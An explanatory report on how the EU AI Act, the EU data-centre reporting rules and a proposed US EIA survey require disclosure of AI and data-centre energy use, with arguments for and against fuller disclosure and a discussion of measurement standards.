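The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in their technical documentation. A developer without power readings may estimate it from the amount of computation. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Green Software Foundation. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

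This wording predates the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, so anyone who relies on it should check the amended text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It includes a form with four entries that bear on energy:

| Entry | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can receive |
|---|---|---|
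| Energy used for training | MWh, to two significant figures | The same |
| Computation used for training | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the nearest power of ten |
| Length of training | Days, and days of chip time | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Computation used for inference | FLOP for a test task | The same |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must give a reason for each request and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, and both must keep the answers confidential. Companies that build products on a model do not receive its energy figures. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

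The form does not define "training", so the figure for the Olmo 3 project could be 1.95 GWh for the final runs alone or 12.3 GWh with experiments and data generation included. Developers must describe their method, in a recommended 100 words, so an official could probably tell which activities a figure includes, but two developers' figures still might not be comparable.

For inference, the form asks for no energy figure at all. A footnote explains that inference energy depends on more than the model, so the form asks only for the computation in a test task of the developer's choosing. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100,000 tokens, the form's own example of a task:

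2 FLOP × 100 billion parameters × 100,000 tokens = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP

That work would use about 60 Wh under Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4o. It could use several times as much on chips that handled one request at a time, but the entry on the form would be the same. The form also leaves out how many requests the model answers, so readers can't work out the total energy use from it.

Developers may enter "N/A" for training energy if a supplier of chips or computing withholds information they need to estimate it. A Member of the European Parliament complained that this lets companies omit a figure the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman then announced an inquiry and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026 (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).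 The complaint seems well founded, because the Act accepts estimates based on computation and developers normally know how much computation they used.

The Act exempts many models with free and open-source licences from this duty, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The exemption probably means little information is lost about projects like Olmo 3, whose developers already publish far more than the form covers.

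### Reporting on a building in the EU

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment has a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Their operators must report on the previous calendar year to a European database by 15 May each year. The first reports were due in September 2024.

Operators take two main energy readings. One meter records everything that enters the site, and others record what passes through the backup power units that feed the computers. Together, these readings give the site's PUE. Operators also report:

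- energy from backup generators and from renewable sources
- water use and reused waste heat
- floor area and the rated power of the computing equipment
- the capacity of servers and storage, and the volume of data traffic.

None of these items separates AI from other computing. Server capacity is of limited help because one permitted method estimates it from the CPU model, which is a poor guide to the capacity of a server whose accelerators do most of the computing.

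The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Averages for a type or size of data centre appear only if the group has at least three sites. The Commission can see the figures for every site, and national governments can see those for sites in their territory, but both must keep them confidential. However, the underlying directive requires countries to make operators publish data about their own sites, except for trade and business secrets.

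A planned label would make some of this information easier to use. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, would grade data centres from A to G on energy efficiency. Class A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and class G covers anything above 1.9. Google's average of 1.09 would be in class A, and the industry average of 1.52 would be in class E. The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. The law firm Philip Lee advises operators to be ready to generate labels from August 2027.

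Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the March draft ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment. The omission could mislead buyers. Suppose two sites do the same work, but one has older chips that often sit idle:

| | Newer, busier chips | Older, often idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for computing | 100 GWh | 150 GWh |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.1 |
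| Total energy | 140 GWh | 165 GWh |
| Class in the March draft | D | A |

The site with the better grade uses 18% more energy. Philip Lee notes that a later review of the scheme may add indicators for computing equipment.

### The American survey

The EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies on 25 March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. It sent web surveys to companies in the two states and interviewed those around the capital in person.

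Tristan Abbey, the agency's administrator, described the pilots in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren as a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey (EIA (2026)). The questions cover annual electricity use, power generated on site, PUE, cooling, servers and the type and age of the building. Each company answers only some of them. Abbey planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. The results will not count as official statistics, although the EIA may use them in published research.

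The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, twice the EU's threshold. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data on the previous year. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the form then needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget.

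According to Voltgrid News, the notice does not say whether companies must respond, though Abbey's letter shows that the EIA wanted a mandatory survey. The notice also does not list the survey questions. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures.

A site can be a building, part of a building or a campus that shares power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the proposal. The report also describes a bill that Congress passed on 1 December, which requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of the electricity industry. The agency would then be able to check operators' answers against a second source.

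### Why the reports can't show energy per model

| | EU AI Act and Code | EU data-centre database | Proposed Form EIA-872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models | Sites with 500 kW or more | Sites with 1 MW or more |
| Development energy | "Training", undefined | Within the site's total | Probably within the site's total |
| Inference energy | None, only FLOP for a test task | Within the site's total | Probably within the site's total |
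| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it | National and EU totals | National statistics |

A data centre runs many models, each of which may also run in other data centres, sometimes in several countries. Even the operator may not know which models are running. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers, and the operator supplies only space, power and cooling. The operator can't tell from its meters whether electricity went to a training run or a payroll system.

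Developers, by contrast, know which jobs they ran but may rent the chips and have no access to the building's meters. For Gemini, Google had records of both the jobs and the building's energy use.

Two more disclosures would help a great deal. Data-centre operators could report how much electricity goes to servers with accelerators, which many could meter without knowing what the servers are used for. Developers could report the energy they use each year for development and for inference separately, including energy used by rented computing. This would require a rule for work that fits both categories, such as generating training data.

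### Arguments for fuller disclosure

The main argument for reporting in the United States is that it would help with planning. The EIA says that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centres, so utilities and regulators have to rely on estimates. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter urging the agency to collect data on hourly, annual and peak consumption every year. Peaks matter because a power system has to meet the highest load, which an annual total doesn't show. The EIA's description of its pilots mentions only annual consumption.

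The letter also argues that the data would show whether companies keep their promises. In March 2026, seven technology companies pledged to supply or pay for the new power generation they need. Checking that pledge would require figures for each company, even if only the government saw them.

In Europe, the case for reporting rests more on comparison and incentives. The European Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026) presents the label as a way to compare sites and encourage efficient design. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* similarly suggests that a common framework would make AI systems easier to compare. *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a research brief, partly blames poor knowledge of AI's footprint on technology companies that restrict access to data.

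These aims require different degrees of openness. Grid planners can work with confidential figures if the agency shares enough detail about location and timing. Customers can't choose a more efficient model or site unless someone publishes figures for each one.

### Arguments against it

Commercial secrecy is the objection that has most influenced the current rules. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) identifies confidentiality as the main difficulty with EU reporting, and the Commission's regulation treats every site's figures as commercially sensitive.

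Competitors could use a reported energy figure to estimate how much computation went into training a model. If a developer reported 112 GWh for a run on H100s, a competitor could assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 15 to 50% utilisation, and infer that the run took between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The estimate wouldn't reveal the data or the methods, which would probably be more useful to a competitor. Outsiders already make such estimates for many leading models. The Code treats this risk inconsistently, because it gives national authorities only a rough figure for computation but a precise one for energy, which they could use to estimate the computation more accurately.

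Cost is a weaker objection, at least for buildings. The EIA estimates that its survey takes respondents 12,200 hours and costs them $1.16 million a year, or about $830 per response. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1 MW site running at half capacity would spend about $350,000 a year on electricity, so responding would add about 0.2% to that. The Commission says its label adds no burden because it uses data that operators already report. Detailed reporting on models could cost much more, since developers would have to match jobs to power readings across several suppliers.

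The Code requires officials to protect the information they receive with adequate cybersecurity. A stronger security objection to publication would be that hourly readings for a named site could help an attacker choose a target or a time to strike. That might justify withholding hourly data, but it is a poor reason to withhold a company's annual total.

The Code's footnote on inference raises a more technical problem, which is that a single energy figure would mix the effects of the model with those of the hardware and how a company runs the model. Fixed test conditions, like those of AI Energy Score, avoid only part of this problem. It is a reason to publish several figures with their measurement boundaries, rather than none.

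### Measurement standards

For buildings, the EU database relies on the EN 50600 series of standards, which specifies where to place the meters and how to calculate PUE. EU law has no equivalent for AI models. Irina Orssich, then the Commission's head of AI policy, said the subject had come up in negotiations over the AI Act but "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews (2024)). Her colleague Kilian Gross said the Commission could make a method legally binding once it had one.

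Article 53(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating energy use, to make developers' documentation "comparable and verifiable". The Commission was still studying these methods in May 2026, when it closed a consultation on how to measure energy in both training and inference. Digital Watch reports that the results will feed into a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI.

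The Act also requires the Commission to request technical standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, supports this work and suggests including a common framework for measuring environmental impact. Until the Commission adopts a method, each developer can choose its own and describe it on the form.
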